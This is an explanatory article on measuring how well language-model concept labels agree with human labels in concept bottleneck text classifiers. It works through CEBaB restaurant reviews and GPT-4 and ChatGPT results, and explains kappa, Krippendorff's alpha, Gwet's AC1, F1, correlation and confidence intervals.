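# Agreement between language-model and human labels for concepts in text classifiers

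## What is a concept label in a text classifier, and who assigns it?

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into categories or rates them, for example by predicting from a restaurant review how many stars the diner gave. Most classifiers today are neural networks that predict the answer directly from the words, and nobody can tell from their millions of internal numbers why one review got two stars and another got four. A concept bottleneck model is a classifier designed to avoid this problem. It scores the text on a list of named properties, such as food quality, and computes the answer only from those scores.

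A concept is one of these named properties that a person can understand and judge from the text. A concept label is the value that an annotator gives one concept for one text, such as "positive", "negative" or "unknown". Annotators used to be people, but since about 2023 researchers have increasingly prompted language models to do the job. They check the models' labels against human labels, which serve as reference labels. How much a good match proves depends a good deal on where in the classifier the labels are used.

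### One review, from text to stars

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older idea and gave it its present name and notation. Their model for knee x-rays first predicted ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs, and then graded the arthritis from those findings. Carried over to text, *x* is the review, *c* is the list of true values for its *k* concepts, and *y* is the correct star rating. A function *g* estimates the concept values from the text, and a function *f* computes the rating from the estimates. A hat marks an estimate:

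*x* → *ĉ* → *ŷ*, where *ĉ* = *g*(*x*) and *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*) = *f*(*g*(*x*))

The numbers in *ĉ* are the concept scores. Koh and colleagues separate concept accuracy, how well *ĉ* matches *c*, from task accuracy, how well *ŷ* matches *y*. Concept accuracy matters to them because the bottleneck lets people correct individual scores. For example, a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can overwrite that one score and get a new grade. Koh and colleagues point out that if *ĉ* does not match *c*, there is no reason to expect such corrections to give meaningful results.

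*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) includes a toy example, the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter," with labels for four concepts and an overall rating of four stars. In the simplest bottleneck, *f* is a weighted sum of the scores plus a starting value.

| Concept | Label | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | positive | +1 | 0.92 | +0.92 |
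| Ambiance | positive | +1 | 0.47 | +0.47 |
| Service | negative | −1 | 0.49 | −0.49 |
| Noise | unknown | 0 | 0.36 | 0 |

With a starting value of 3, the middle of the scale, the sum is 3.90, which rounds to four stars. A real classifier would learn its weights from rated reviews. The weights here are illustrative. Changing a concept from negative to positive raises its score by two points, so each weight is half the average change in stars that Abraham and colleagues measured for that change.

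Suppose the annotator makes one mistake. If it labels the noise "positive", the sum rises to 4.26 and the prediction is still four stars. If it labels the food "negative", the sum drops to 2.06 and the prediction falls to two stars. Counting matching labels gives both mistakes the same weight.

Converting labels to scores also involves a choice. The Text Bottleneck Model in *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck* (Ludan, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) scores "positive" as +1, "negative" as −1, and both "uncertain" and "not applicable" as 0. A review that both praises and criticizes a product's build quality therefore gets the same score as one that never mentions it, and an annotator who confuses "uncertain" with "not applicable" lowers agreement without changing any prediction. Placing "unknown" exactly halfway between "positive" and "negative"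 is also a simplification. In the data of Abraham and colleagues, editing a complaint about service out of a review raised its rating by 0.91 stars on average, while editing out praise lowered it by 0.53.

### The price of labelling by hand

Every concept needs a value for every text, so the work grows with the number of texts times the number of concepts. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks*, note that text is difficult to label because an annotator may have to read an entire text to label one concept. People also keep thinking of new concepts, and annotators have to go back through the texts for each one.

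Abraham and colleagues paid crowdworkers US$0.35 to label a batch of ten examples. Five workers labelled each example, so each cost 17.5 cents, which is affordable for four concepts and thousands of reviews. But *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) used 476 concepts on DBpedia, a topic-classification dataset with 560,000 training texts. Labelling every text for every concept would take 266,560,000 judgements, even with only one worker making each. At 3.5 cents per judgement, that would cost about $9.3 million.

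Language models made each concept label cheaper but did not reduce the number of labels needed. Ludan and colleagues trained on 250 texts and tested on 250 for most of their datasets because of query costs. *ClinStructor* (2025), a method for clinical notes, extracts all features in one step to avoid this limit. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, still describe a trade-off between trying many candidate concepts and the cost of extracting their values.

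### What the language model does in the classifier

In a Text Bottleneck Model, the language model acts as *g* every time the classifier runs. Ludan and colleagues used GPT-4, which first proposes concepts by looking at texts that the current classifier gets wrong. Each concept then gets a written record with a name, a description, a question, the permitted answers, a guide to choosing among them, and a score for each answer. For "menu variety", the question is how the review describes the variety and originality of the menu. GPT-4 answers it without worked examples and copies out the supporting words. A linear layer then adds up the weighted scores. GPT-4 has to answer the question for every concept on each new review, so the number of queries grows with the number of concepts.

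Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, object that this is not strictly a concept bottleneck model, because GPT-4 detects the concepts at prediction time. The star rating still depends only on the concept scores, but those scores now come from a second opaque system, which is why it is useful to check them against human labels.

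In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026) prompt Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to answer ten yes/no questions about each text in one call. They feed the answers to logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. They observe that errors in these answers go directly into the classifier's training data. Errors also enter the classifier's input at prediction time, since the same model answers the questions for every new text.

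In Tan and colleagues' framework, C3M, ChatGPT labels concepts only in the training texts. Its prompt contains three human-labeled examples, one each for positive, negative and unknown, followed by the text to be labeled. A much smaller network, such as BERT, learns from a mixture of human and ChatGPT labels to produce its own concept scores. ChatGPT is not used after training. The final layer receives the small network's activations, which are continuous numbers rather than the three-way labels.

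If ChatGPT's labels match human labels on the training texts, the training labels are good. But the deployed classifier uses concept scores produced by the small network, and these can differ from the labels for two reasons. The network may fail to learn a concept, or joint training may change the concept. Tan and colleagues train the concepts and the final answer jointly, and Koh and colleagues had already described joint training as letting the model refine its version of the concepts to improve its predictions. Testing whether the deployed scores match human judgement therefore requires comparing them with human labels on texts that the network did not train on.

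Yu and Zhao (2026), in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into a Graph of Concept Predictors*, also use a large model to label the concepts and then run a set of small predictors without it. Their design is not a strict bottleneck, because the predictor of the final answer also takes the text as input. They drop concepts whose labels look nearly random, which in practice means labels that split close to half and half. Without human labels, a concept whose labels the large model guessed cannot be distinguished by this test from one that really is present in half the texts.

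In a third arrangement, an expert chooses the concepts. For CHiLL, a system for clinical notes, a radiologist wrote the yes/no questions, such as whether the patient has a normal cardiac silhouette. McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues (2023), in *CHiLL*, put these questions to Flan-T5, an open model that hospitals can run on their own machines, and trained a linear model on the answers. Here too the language model has to score every new text. CHiLL differs from a Text Bottleneck Model in who chooses the questions, and the same radiologist could later supply reference labels for some of them.

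McInerney and colleagues also tried a finer score than yes or no. It is the probability that the model gives to "yes", as a share of the probability it gives to either answer:

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

These graded scores gave better final predictions than yes/no answers on all four tasks. Comparing only yes/no labels loses the extra information in the scores, because it treats a "yes" at 0.51 and a "yes" at 0.99 as the same.

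### Scoring without a judgement

Sun and colleagues avoid asking a model to judge at all. Their method, CB-LLM, uses an embedding model, a network that turns any piece of text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score of a concept is the dot product of two such lists, one for the concept's name and one for the text:

*S*(*x*, *c*) = *E*(*c*) · *E*(*x*)

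This took about 1.6 hours on the largest datasets, where an eight-billion-parameter language model needed 8.8 hours to label 1,000 texts. Similarity is looser than a judgement, though, since a text can be close in meaning to "good service" because it complains about the lack of it. Sun and colleagues therefore set a concept's score to zero whenever the text belongs to a different category from the one for which ChatGPT proposed the concept. A small network then learns the corrected scores, much as in C3M.

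*Gated Concept Adapters* (November 2026) lists Text Bottleneck Models and CB-LLM among several closely related approaches and uses CB-LLM as a baseline for sorting news by topic. Unlike many of these approaches, its design does not rely on an explicit list of concepts or on a single concept stage near the output.

### The CEBaB reviews

Much of the evidence on agreement comes from one dataset, CEBaB (Causal Estimation-Based Benchmark), which Abraham and colleagues built to test methods of explaining classifiers. They needed pairs of reviews that differ in one concept and in little else. Such pairs do not occur naturally. Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) explain in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* that nobody ever observes the text the same writer would have produced had one thing been different.

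Crowdworkers started from 2,299 reviews on the booking site OpenTable and edited each one towards a stated goal, such as making the food bad or removing any sign of what the food was like, while leaving the rest unchanged. For example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" might become "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter." The result was 15,089 texts. The concepts are food, service, ambiance and noise, and each is labelled positive, negative or unknown, where unknown means that the text does not express an opinion. Each concept label came from five crowdworkers, and five gave each text an overall rating from one to five stars. The values are unevenly spread, with food unknown in about 19% of the texts with a food label and noise unknown in about 62% of those with a noise label.

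CEBaB is probably an easy test for a model annotator. Unlike ordinary reviews, most of its texts are edits meant to give a concept a particular value, and in 99% of the edits the majority of labellers chose the value the editor intended.

### Majority labels

Researchers usually combine five votes into one reference label. In CEBaB, a text receives a label if at least three of the five workers chose it; otherwise it counts as "no majority". There was no majority in 667 of 46,653 cases (1.4%).

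The low figure leaves out a good deal of disagreement, because a three-to-two vote produces the same label as a unanimous one. "Every request was honored and very friendly staff" got three votes for unknown food quality and two for positive. "The food was average, but the service was terrible" got three negative votes on food, one unknown and one positive. Its majority label is "negative", so a model annotator that answers "unknown" is marked wrong, although one of the five people gave the same answer. The review may also fit the scheme badly, because the scheme has no value for food that is neither good nor bad.

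Abraham and colleagues released the individual votes, but when they divided the data, they put every text without a majority, along with all texts edited from the same original, into the training portion. A study that measures agreement on the test portion therefore leaves out the cases on which people were most divided. In their check of GPT-4, Ludan and colleagues instead set the reference label to "uncertain" where the crowdworkers had no clear majority, so the model had to predict "uncertain" to match it.

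### Validity, faithfulness and plausibility

Agreement with reference labels is evidence about concept validity, the degree to which a concept score measures what the concept's name says. A score can predict the classifier's answer well without measuring the named concept. Researchers at the University of Cambridge found in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) that the concepts learned by image classifiers did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. The correction step in CB-LLM shows how a similar problem can arise in text. If ChatGPT proposed "delicious food" as a concept for positive reviews, a negative review that praises the food gets a training score of zero for that concept. The score then partly reflects the review's overall verdict, not just what it says about the food.

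A classifier's explanation of its prediction, such as "four stars, because the food was good", is faithful to the degree that it describes what actually produced the prediction, and plausible to the degree that it looks right to people, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on keeping the two apart. They also warn that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable", which designers of concept bottlenecks often make, still needs checking.

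## How is agreement between a language model and people measured?

The simplest measure is the share of texts on which the model annotator and the human annotator chose the same label. Researchers call this percent agreement, or accuracy when they treat the human label as the right answer. For *N* texts:

*P*ₒ = (number of texts with matching labels) / *N*

Tan and colleagues published this figure for the eight concepts that people had labelled. They compared ChatGPT's labels with human ones on 5,113 CEBaB reviews and 200 IMDB film reviews. In CEBaB, ChatGPT matched 77.9% of the human labels for food and 77.7% of those for noise. Tan and colleagues concluded that language models are "surprisingly proficient at identifying language concepts".

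ChatGPT's scores on food and noise are almost the same, but its food score is much better when compared with always giving the most common label. For noise, that label is "unknown", and a program that always gave it would have scored 78.7%, one percentage point more than ChatGPT. On food, where the most common label is "positive", the same approach would have scored only 40.8%. ChatGPT made about 1,140 errors on noise, but people found an opinion about noise in only 1,087 reviews. At least fifty of those errors must therefore be reviews that people marked "unknown" and ChatGPT marked "positive" or "negative".

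Percent agreement doesn't account for how often labels would match by chance. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives two reasons why chance agreement varies between studies. One is the number of possible labels. Two annotators who choose at random agree half the time on a yes/no question and a third of the time when there are three options, so chance agreement is higher in a study with yes/no concepts than in one that uses CEBaB's three values. The other is prevalence, or how common each label is. If 95% of texts take one of two values and two annotators assign labels at random in those proportions, they agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the texts, so an observed agreement of 90% would be worse than chance.

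### Cohen's kappa

Chance-corrected measures subtract the agreement expected from luck. The best known is Cohen's kappa, for two annotators:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₑ is the chance agreement. The bottom of the fraction is the most that two annotators could achieve beyond chance, and the top is what they did achieve. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less. To find *P*ₑ, multiply the human share of each label by the model's share of the same label, then add up the products:

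*P*ₑ = Σ *h*ₖ*m*ₖ

Here *h*ₖ is the share of texts to which people gave label *k*, and *m*ₖ is the model's share.

Tan and colleagues did not report κ. They did publish the human label frequencies, and these are enough for an estimate if one assumes that ChatGPT used each label as often as people did. Chance agreement is then the sum of the squared human shares. For food and noise this gives:

Food: *P*ₑ = 0.331² + 0.408² + 0.261² ≈ 0.344, so κ ≈ (0.779 − 0.344) / (1 − 0.344) ≈ 0.66

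Noise: *P*ₑ = 0.126² + 0.086² + 0.787² ≈ 0.643, so κ ≈ (0.777 − 0.643) / (1 − 0.643) ≈ 0.38

The table does the same for all eight concepts. The first four are from CEBaB and the last four from IMDB.

| Concept | Most common human label | ChatGPT's accuracy | Chance agreement | Estimated κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | positive, 40.8% | 77.9% | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Ambiance | unknown, 65.2% | 69.2% | 0.49 | 0.40 |
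| Service | unknown, 48.2% | 78.7% | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| Noise | unknown, 78.7% | 77.7% | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Acting | negative, 38.0% | 73.0% | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Storyline | negative, 40.0% | 64.0% | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Emotional arousal | negative, 37.0% | 60.5% | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Cinematography | negative, 59.0% | 66.5% | 0.43 | 0.41 |

By accuracy, noise is well ahead of emotional arousal, 77.7% to 60.5%. By κ they are about level.

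The κ estimate for noise depends heavily on how often ChatGPT is assumed to have given each label. If it answered "unknown" for 90% of the reviews and divided the rest between "negative" and "positive" in the human proportions, its accuracy of 77.7% would give a κ of 0.21. If it answered "unknown" for only 65%, κ would be 0.50. For the program that always answers "unknown", κ is exactly 0, because its accuracy and its chance agreement are both 78.7%. Readers could calculate κ without assuming these frequencies if a study published the full table of human labels against model labels.

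### Krippendorff's alpha

Kappa treats all mistakes alike, although confusing "positive" with "negative" moves a concept score twice as far as confusing either with "unknown". Krippendorff's alpha can take this into account. It starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the average distance between two labels for the same text, and *D*ₑ is the average distance between two labels drawn from the whole collection, regardless of text. The researcher chooses how to measure distance. For unordered labels, the distance is 0 if two labels match and 1 if they don't. For numbers, it is usually the squared difference. Alpha also works with more than two annotators and with missing labels, so it suits crowdsourced data, where different people label different texts.

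The choice of distances can change α a great deal. For ChatGPT's 77.9% on food, still assuming equal frequencies, α is 0.66 if the labels are unordered. If the labels are scored −1, 0 and +1 and differences are squared, α would be about 0.85 if every mistake were a confusion with "unknown", but about 0.40 if every mistake swapped "positive" and "negative". Squared differences are only sensible if "unknown" lies halfway between "positive" and "negative", which is not quite true for service in CEBaB. Artstein and Poesio like alpha's flexibility but warn that different distances produce different values from the same labels, which makes any single value harder to interpret. Weighted κ has the same advantage and the same difficulty.

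For two annotators and unordered labels, α and κ are nearly equivalent. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a recent guide to these measures, describes them as mathematically equivalent, but Artstein and Poesio show that they estimate chance agreement differently. α pools both annotators' label frequencies, while κ keeps them separate. If a model uses the label "unknown" more often than people do, κ counts some of the resulting disagreement as expected and is slightly higher than α. In Artstein and Poesio's example of 100 utterances, where one annotator used a label 40 times and the other 30 times, κ is 0.348 and the pooled coefficient is 0.341. The gap is usually about this small. They recommend pooled coefficients for judging whether a labelling procedure is reproducible, because a difference in how often annotators use each label is itself a failure to reproduce the labels.

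### Precision, recall and F1 for each value

Kappa and alpha each give one number per concept, so they can't show whether a model misses complaints about noise or marks complaints that aren't there. To tell these errors apart, researchers take one value at a time, such as "negative" for noise, and count the texts that both the model and people marked negative (true positives, TP), those that only the model marked negative (false positives, FP), and those that only people marked negative (false negatives, FN).

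precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's "negative" labels that people confirm, and recall is the share of people's "negative" labels that the model finds. F1 combines the two and is low whenever either is low. A model that always answers "unknown" on noise has a recall of 100%, a precision of 78.7% and an F1 of 88% for "unknown", but an F1 of 0 for "negative" and "positive". Its accuracy is 78.7%, but its macro-F1, the unweighted average of the three F1 scores, is 29%.

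F1 still doesn't show how many mistakes are of each kind. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reviews complain about noise. One model finds 60 of the complaints and wrongly flags 20 other reviews. Another finds 80 and wrongly flags 60. Both have an F1 of 67%, but the first misses twice as many complaints. When models select papers for a literature review, people usually catch an irrelevant paper later, but a wrongly excluded one is lost. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) therefore reports the number of missed items separately. In a concept classifier, which mistake does more harm depends on the concept's weight and on what the prediction is for.

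F1 does not count texts that both sides left unmarked, and it does not correct for chance agreement. Swapping the roles of the model and the human leaves F1 unchanged, because precision and recall trade places, so researchers can also use it to measure agreement between two people. Tan and colleagues reported a strict-matching F1 of 85.74% between the two students who labelled the IMDB reviews. This figure cannot be compared with ChatGPT's accuracy of 60.5% to 73.0% on the same reviews, because F1 and accuracy measure different things.

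### Correlation for ordered scores

Some concepts have graded scores, for example a rating from 1 to 5 or the probability of "yes" that CHiLL uses. Exact matches are then rare or meaningless, and researchers often report a correlation. Pearson's *r* measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line:

*r* = cov(*h*, *m*) / (*s*ₕ*s*ₘ)

Here cov is the covariance of the human and model scores, which is large when they rise and fall together, and *s*ₕ and *s*ₘ are their standard deviations. Spearman's ρ is the same calculation on ranks, so it measures only how closely the model's ordering of the texts matches the human ordering.

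Correlation ignores a constant shift. If people score four reviews 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the model scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5, then *r* and ρ are both 1, although not one score matches. Pearson's *r* also ignores stretching: a model that gives 1, 3, 5 and 7 gets an *r* of 1 too. James therefore treats correlation as a measure of association, not of agreement, and describes a stricter alternative, the concordance correlation coefficient, which falls when the averages or the spreads differ:

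ρ꜀ = 2 cov(*h*, *m*) / (*s*ₕ² + *s*ₘ² + (*h̄* − *m̄*)²)

For the shifted scores above it is 0.71.

If the classifier's final layer was trained on the same model's scores, it can absorb a constant shift in its starting value, and the predictions stay the same. If it was trained on human labels and then receives the model's scores, the shift changes every prediction. With the illustrative food weight of 0.92 from the lobster review, food scores that are half a point too high would add 0.46 stars to every rating. In either case, the shift matters to anyone who reads the scores as an explanation, because a 4 that should be a 3 is still wrong.

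### Rare concepts

κ can be low even when two annotators agree on nearly every text, because chance agreement is high when a concept is rare. Suppose people mark 20 of 1,000 reviews as mentioning food poisoning. A model also marks 20 reviews, and 10 of them are among those the people marked. The model and the people disagree on 20 reviews and agree on 98%. Chance agreement is 0.02² + 0.98² = 0.961, so κ is only 0.49. For a concept present in half the texts, the same 98% agreement would give a κ of 0.96.

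This effect is called the "kappa paradox", and it appears regularly in current work. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which studies social media comments about harms from AI, κ between two human annotators fell to 0.000 on some subsets because one annotator had chosen the common label every time. If both annotators do that, chance agreement is 1, so the formula divides by zero and κ is undefined.

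Artstein and Poesio argue that the low values are justified. To be reliable, annotators must be able to tell the categories apart, and where one category is very common, they can agree on almost everything without telling anything apart. They show that for a rare label κ is approximately

κ ≈ δ / (δ + ε)

where δ is the share of texts that both annotators gave the rare label, and ε is half the share on which they disagree. In the food poisoning example both are 0.01, which gives 0.5. So κ here is roughly the answer to a useful question: of the texts that one side marked, how many did the other side mark too?

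Other statisticians think that κ overestimates chance agreement in these cases and prefer Gwet's AC1. It has the same form as κ but a different chance term. *Labeling Free-text Data using Language Model Ensembles* (2025) gives the version for *K* labels:

*P*ₑ = Σ *p*ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ) / (*K* − 1)

Here *p*ₖ is the share of all annotators' labels that are label *k*. This chance term shrinks as one label increasingly dominates, while the one in κ grows. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, argue for AC1 with a real example in which three evaluators classified 57 medical trials as randomizing either individuals or communities. Observed agreement was 0.842, κ was 0.042 and AC1 was 0.881. Zec and colleagues conclude that it might always be appropriate to use AC1.

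A κ near zero fairly describes the panel's agreement, because nothing in these data indicates that the panel could recognize a community trial. One of the three evaluators labeled all 57 trials "individual". The other two used "community" four and six times, and the published figures imply that they chose the same trial only once.

The noise labels of Tan and colleagues raise the same doubt. Assuming equal frequencies, ChatGPT's AC1 is higher on noise (0.73) than on food (0.67). But the program that always answers "unknown" has an even higher AC1 on noise, 0.76. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, found the general pattern in simulations. When annotators assigned a label at random to 20% of items, AC1 averaged 0.53 and the kappa-type coefficient was about zero. They consider the two coefficients suited to different questions and recommend choosing the main one before seeing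 the results.

Cohen's κ and AC1 can move in opposite directions. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026), four language-model systems looked for loan conditions in companies' annual reports. Changing the rule for which documents counted brought the labels closer to an even split. Cohen's κ then rose and AC1 fell for all six pairs of systems, solely because the measures' estimates of chance agreement changed.

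For concept labels, precision and recall for the rare value are more informative than either coefficient. In the food poisoning example both are 50%, which is easy to understand and doesn't depend on a formula for chance agreement. But the recall is based on only 20 reviews, so its 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the sample, is wide, at roughly 28% to 72%.

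Including more texts with the rare value would make the estimate of agreement more precise. Artstein and Poesio cite Krippendorff's rule that every category should be common enough in the sample to produce at least five agreements by chance. A random sample needs 20 texts to meet this rule at a prevalence of 50%, but 12,500 at a prevalence of 2%, because chance agreement on the rare label then occurs in only 0.02² of texts. Looking for texts with the rare value and adding them to the sample takes much less work than labeling a random sample that large.

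If researchers pick only texts that the model has marked, they can't see the ones it missed, so they also need a sample of unmarked texts. Including extra rare cases also makes those cases more common in the sample than in the real data. If food poisoning reviews made up half the sample, the same model's precision would rise from 50% to 98%, only because there would be fewer ordinary reviews for it to mark by mistake. Researchers have to weight the results back to the original proportions before they report precision, percent agreement or κ.

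### Confidence intervals

The IMDB figures come from only 200 reviews. For an accuracy *P*ₒ on *N* independent texts, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

*P*ₒ ± 1.96 × √(*P*ₒ(1 − *P*ₒ) / *N*)

For emotional arousal, the 95% confidence interval for agreement is 0.605 ± 1.96 × √(0.605 × 0.395 / 200), or 53.7% to 67.3%. Agreement on storyline was 64.0%, which is inside that range, so these data are not enough to conclude that ChatGPT was worse at emotional arousal than at storyline. If we treat chance agreement, *P*ₑ, as fixed, we can divide the margin of error by 1 − *P*ₑ to get the margin for κ. The κ estimate of 0.40 for emotional arousal then has a wide interval, roughly 0.30 to 0.50.

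On the 5,113 CEBaB reviews, the same formula gives a margin of about one percentage point for food. This margin is somewhat too narrow, because the formula assumes that the texts are independent, and many CEBaB texts are edits of the same original. A model that mislabels the original may well mislabel its edited versions too.

The bootstrap can deal with this, and it also works for κ, α and F1. It draws many samples from the data, each the same size as the original and with repeats allowed, and recalculates the statistic for each one. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. For CEBaB, it should draw whole families of edited reviews instead of single texts. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which compares the labels two language models gave to research papers, used 2,000 such samples and reported percent agreement, κ and AC1 for each label.

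An interval of this kind covers only the chance variation that comes from sampling the texts. It does not account for mistakes in the human labels or for how the results might change if the prompt were worded differently.

### Averages over concepts

Studies often report one average across many concepts, which can hide poor agreement on one of them. ChatGPT's average accuracy on the four CEBaB concepts is 75.9%, and its accuracy on noise is above that average even though noise has the lowest κ of the four. Averaging κ instead helps only partly. If nine concepts have a κ of 0.80 and one has a κ of 0, the average is still 0.72, but one of the classifier's ten input scores agrees with human labels no better than chance. If the final layer gives that concept a large weight, many predictions will depend on it.

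Long lists of concepts inflate percent agreement, because most concepts are absent from most texts and everybody agrees that they are absent. Menzner and Leidner give an example in which three people marked 31 possible types of bias in four news sentences. Percent agreement over all types was 91.4% and AC1 was 0.90, but the kappa-type coefficient was 0.23. The annotators never used 20 of the 31 types. Without those 20, percent agreement drops to 75.8% and AC1 to 0.65, while the kappa-type coefficient does not change. For single types, the kappa-type coefficient ranged from −0.13 for political bias to 1.00 for faulty analogy. Four sentences are far too few to judge the annotators, but the same arithmetic applies to a classifier with hundreds of concepts.

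Menzner and Leidner also show that an overall kappa-type coefficient is a weighted average across concepts, in which a concept with prevalence *p* has weight 2*p*(1 − *p*). A concept present in half the texts therefore counts about thirteen times as much as one present in 2% of them, and a model could fail completely on the rare concept with hardly any effect on the overall coefficient. Reporting every concept separately, with its prevalence, avoids this problem.

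### What counts as good agreement?

Many papers describe κ values in words, usually on a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. They called values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch recommended the scale as a guideline but acknowledged that its divisions were arbitrary. Krippendorff proposed stricter limits for content analysis, with 0.80 for good reliability and 0.67 as the minimum for tentative conclusions. ChatGPT's estimated 0.66 for food is "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale but just below Krippendorff's minimum.

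The Landis and Koch labels are even less suitable for AC1 than for κ, because AC1 tends to be higher when one label dominates. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls it inappropriate to apply the scale to AC1. On that scale, the AC1 from always answering "unknown" about noise would count as "substantial" agreement.

Artstein and Poesio called the choice of an adequate level of agreement "little more than a black art". Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) note in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that there is still no established rule for whether an F1 of, for example, 0.6 is enough to let a model replace people. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) describe one difficulty in *ALTRA-TEST*: individual people don't match the majority label perfectly either, so the highest realistic score differs from task to task. Both groups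 therefore compare the model with individual human annotators instead of with a fixed cut-off.

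## How closely did model labels match human labels in concept-bottleneck studies?

People had already labelled CEBaB's reviews for food, service, ambiance and noise. But when Ludan and colleagues built a Text Bottleneck Model for these reviews, GPT-4 generated its own concepts, such as "menu variety" and "reviewer expectations", which had no human labels. The researchers therefore asked people to answer the questions that GPT-4 had answered, both for the reviews and for Fake News, a dataset for classifying news articles as real or fake.

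### GPT-4 on reviews and on news

The raters in Ludan and colleagues' study, whom the paper calls crowd workers, were volunteers from a graduate AI class of 98 students and earned extra credit for taking part. They read the texts and answered each concept question themselves, with "none of the above" as an additional option, rather than grading GPT-4's answers. Ludan and colleagues instructed the June 2023 version of GPT-4 to weigh the snippets it copied from the text against the answer guide and to avoid guessing.

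For each concept, Ludan and colleagues calculated how often GPT-4 gave exactly the same answer as the students and how strongly the two sets of scores correlated (Pearson's *r*).

| Result over all concepts | CEBaB | Fake News |
|---|---|---|
| Median exact match | 89.3% | 54.9% |
| Average exact match | 82.4% | 57.1% |
| Median correlation | 0.814 | 0.317 |
| Average correlation | 0.759 | 0.305 |

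GPT-4's labels agreed well with human labels on CEBaB. The median correlation of 0.814 shows that GPT-4 followed the differences between reviews, since always answering "not applicable" might produce a high exact match on concepts that few reviews mention but could not produce a correlation. The median exact match is also higher than the 69% to 79% that Tan and colleagues found for ChatGPT on CEBaB's original four concepts, but the concepts and raters were different, so the gap doesn't measure progress from ChatGPT to GPT-4.

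On CEBaB, both averages are lower than the medians, so a few concepts scored much lower than the rest. Some others may have been too easy to label. Ludan and colleagues trained five classifiers on CEBaB under the same conditions, and the two most accurate used concepts such as "Dining Experience" and "Overall Restaurant Quality", which nearly repeat the classifier's own task of predicting the star rating. A model and a person can easily agree on these concepts, but their agreement is little evidence that the model can separate one aspect of a meal from another.

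Ludan and colleagues do not state how many texts the students scored or how many students scored each one, so readers cannot calculate confidence intervals for these figures. They also do not report how often the students agreed with each other. An exact match of 54.9% would be poor if the students nearly always agreed, but respectable if they agreed only 60% of the time.

### Concepts that the text cannot settle

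Ludan and colleagues attribute most of the drop on Fake News to concepts that are hard to measure. Their example is "Fact Checking", where GPT-4 generated the claim that a text could be fact-checked, although the model had no access to outside sources.

For the restaurant reviews, a reader can answer questions such as "What does the review say about the service?" from the text alone. For the news articles, GPT-4's concepts included "misleading information", with the possible answers "misleading", "accurate" and "uncertain", and the right answer depends on facts outside the text. One article in the dataset reports that Wells Fargo's third-quarter profit rose by 2% to $6 billion, and another that Toshiba's nuclear unit Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy. Both read like ordinary business news. The dataset lists the first as fake and the second as real, but a reader who doesn't remember the events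 can't tell which is which.

The careful answer to such a question is usually "uncertain". An annotator who picks "accurate" or "misleading" anyway has to rely on cues such as the article's tone, memories of the news or a sense of what sounds likely. GPT-4 and a student may rely on different cues and so disagree even though neither has misread the text, which better reading skills would not fix. A model with web search might get closer to the truth, but it would be using evidence that raters who see only the article don't have.

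The median exact match for the Fake News concepts was 54.9%, so at least half of them scored at or below that level, and "Fact Checking" alone cannot explain the drop. If hard-to-measure concepts caused most of it, there must have been many of them. Several others on GPT-4's list look similarly hard to measure, including "non-credible sources" and "unverified sources".

The resulting classifier classified 75.5% of the news articles correctly, compared with 95.0% for a version of GPT-3.5 that Ludan and colleagues trained directly on the task. They suggest that poor concept measurement may be one reason for the gap.

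### Split votes counted as "uncertain"

The rule that turned votes without a clear majority into "uncertain" probably also lowered the Fake News figures. If two of five raters call an article misleading, two call it accurate and one is uncertain, GPT-4 counts as wrong if it answers either "misleading" or "accurate", even though two raters agree with it.

If people split on 30% of the articles and GPT-4 always gives a definite answer, its exact match cannot be higher than 70%. The rule probably lowers exact match much less on reviews, because CEBaB's crowdworkers nearly always reached a majority. However, they were judging the four original concepts, not GPT-4's.

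The rule also affects the correlation, because every split vote sets the human score to 0, the middle of the scale. If this happens often, the human scores have little variation for GPT-4's scores to correlate with.

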